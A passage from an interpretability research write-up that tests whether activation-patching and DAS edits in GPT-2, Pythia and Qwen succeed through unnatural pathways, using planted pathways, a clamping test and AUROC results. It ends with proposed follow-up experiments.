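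Clamping a neuron with an unnatural value to its natural range should weaken the answer if the answer depends on that value, and should make little difference otherwise. A second version first moves the later activations toward naturally occurring combinations, then clamps them. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and tasks.

| Planted pathway | Distance measures | Clamping | Moving toward natural combinations, then clamping |
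|---|---|---|---|
| Some neurons leave their natural range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Every neuron stays within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The scores in the first row are high partly because these pathways have exactly the feature that clamping is designed to detect. The second row is the harder test, and clamping alone scored 0.70 or less on it in the three larger models. The second version did better on most tasks, but it was near chance on the gender task in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen (0.48).

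Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. On the gender task, with pathways of the first three kinds, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their preference from the planted units. On the agreement task, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but as high as 76% in Qwen. On the gender task in GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded in 87 to 89% of cases. But the penalty didn't help much when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carried most of the natural signal. DAS succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its successes still relied on the planted pathways.

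### How often this happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong. To estimate how often it does, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the original models and counted the successful edits that lost more than a typical natural preference does. For ordinary patching, average differences and DAS, the rate was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and Pythia, and zero in Qwen.

They then tried the restricted version of DAS, which can't use the direction that ordinary DAS found or the directions along which the activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of those high-variance directions excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes failed the clamping test. The model probably carries the relevant information in more directions than the researchers excluded. But in Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task (about 32%) failed the test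 with one high-variance direction excluded, and 47 of 155 failed with four excluded.

These are only candidates for wrong-route successes, because nobody knows which route an unmodified model uses. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which could make the answer seem to depend more on unusual activity than it does. The restricted method succeeded in only 6% of attempts on average, so the candidates make up about 2% of all attempts. They involved neurons that are active on natural prompts but that the edit pushed outside their normal range, not neurons that are usually silent.

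The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of false route. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-route successes when neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it could miss a false route that runs through attention or earlier tokens.

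### Would more consequences expose a false route?

Liu and Chen's tasks score a single choice between two words, so they can't show whether a model that answers correctly by an unnatural route would keep answering correctly over a longer set of questions. That probably depends on where the route ends.

If an unnatural pathway affects only the answer, further questions should expose it. A pathway that only makes "blue" more likely will give the wrong answer after a swap, and the move-swap control in the quaternion experiment would detect one that always favors the same sign. A pathway that only favors "are" wouldn't lead the model to use "they" in the next sentence, except through the influence of the "are" it had just written.

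But a false route can also end at the representation that the model normally uses. The MLP direction in GPT-2 seems to work this way. After the patch, the MLP's output carried a strong signal about name order, along a direction that determines which name later attention heads copy. From there, the model may choose the name much as it usually does. It could then answer further questions about name order consistently, even though that MLP doesn't normally supply the signal.

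Such an edit could change what the model takes the order of the names to be, even though it would not show that the MLP stores that order. Every activation edit gives a state an unusual cause, but people can also acquire beliefs in strange ways, for example by misremembering a dream. For the question of belief, the state's cause matters less than whether the model draws consequences from the state in its normal way.

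A false route can also produce the right answer in some contexts and the wrong one in others. Grant and colleagues extended their small network with a context value and a third class, C. When the context value is below 0.75, the edited network gives the intended answer, "A". Between 0.75 and 1, it answers "C", although no natural input would lead to "C" in that range. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the problem. Testing more contexts makes it easier to find, but Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test them all.

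If researchers train a direction on stories with shakes and swaps and then test it on other stories with shakes and swaps, the search may have found a route that handles only those two operations. It would be better to train the direction on one operation and test it on others, such as emptying a box into the drawer.

Researchers could help settle how much protection this gives by planting pathways in a model that tracks a changing state. They could learn an edit from one operation, then compare genuine and wrong-route successes on the other operations. They would need to plant some pathways that push the answer directly and others that write to the model's own record of the state, because the test should catch the first kind much more easily.
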